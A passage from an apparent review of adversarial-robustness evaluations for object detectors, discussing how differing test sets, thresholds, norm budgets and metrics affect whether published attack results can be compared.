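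This is a sensible control, but it gives each model its own set of test images. For one model, only 305 of 999 street images qualified. The confidence thresholds also differed, at 0.5 for ordinary detectors and 0.3 for those that take category names as text. An attack that lowers a person's confidence from 0.9 to 0.4 would therefore succeed against an ordinary detector but fail against one that takes category names. Liang and colleagues state these choices, so readers can allow for them.

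Their results also show that Armory's error types don't suit every model. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B lost 20.1% of the people, almost always because it drew a box in the wrong place. Armory's categories would presumably record each such case as a disappearance plus a hallucination. The minimum record allows measures like these because it describes the test and doesn't require every field to use the same score.

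### Which published results could share an axis

Some results can be compared without conversion because the studies used the same set-up. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) copied the set-up Yahn and colleagues had used for AFOG, with COCO images, an L∞ budget of 8 and ten steps of 2 levels. AFOG reduced DETR to 4.1 mAP, and the new attack reduced it to 0.97. For a DINO detector with a Swin-L backbone, the scores were 7.3 and 1.44. The clean scores also match, which suggests that the detectors and images are the same. The AFOG results of Winter and colleagues aren't comparable with these because they used different images, a different IoU threshold and a budget of 30.

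L∞ results convert to the L2 norm in one direction. On a 300 × 300 colour image, a perturbation that changes no value by more than 2 levels has an L2 norm of at most:

(2/255) × √270,000 ≈ 4.1

An attacker with an L2 budget of 4.1 could therefore use any of these perturbations. If Zhang and Wang's ordinary SSD takes images of that size, its score of about 4 mAP at an L∞ budget of 2 is an upper bound on its score at an L2 budget of 4.1. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because an L2 budget of 4.1 also lets the attacker change 16 colour values from black to full brightness, which far exceeds an L∞ budget of 2.

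The sizes of the two EBAD perturbations are only partly recoverable. Winter and colleagues measured an average L2 norm of 4,224, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 5.6 levels in a photograph of 500 × 375 pixels. Nguyen and colleagues report a PSNR of 31.7 decibels, which corresponds to 6.6 levels by the usual definition. However, their printed formula divides by the number of pixels instead of the number of colour values, which would make the change 3.8 levels. Without knowing which formula their program used, one can't say which study's perturbation was larger.

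Classifier results can be plotted together even when studies summarize them differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators* notes that some studies report the success rate at a fixed budget, while others report the median size of a successful perturbation. Both are points on the same robustness curve, because the median is the budget at which half the images fail. This doesn't work for detectors, because AP does not define a smallest successful perturbation for each image.

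Readers can't convert success rates with different definitions, or average confidences, into AP values. They also can't convert AP50 into COCO's average over ten IoU thresholds without the predicted boxes. Armory's patch results can't be plotted against patch size until someone adds the size from the original files. For the other conversions, the original researchers would have to publish the detectors' output, if they still have it, or rerun the tests.
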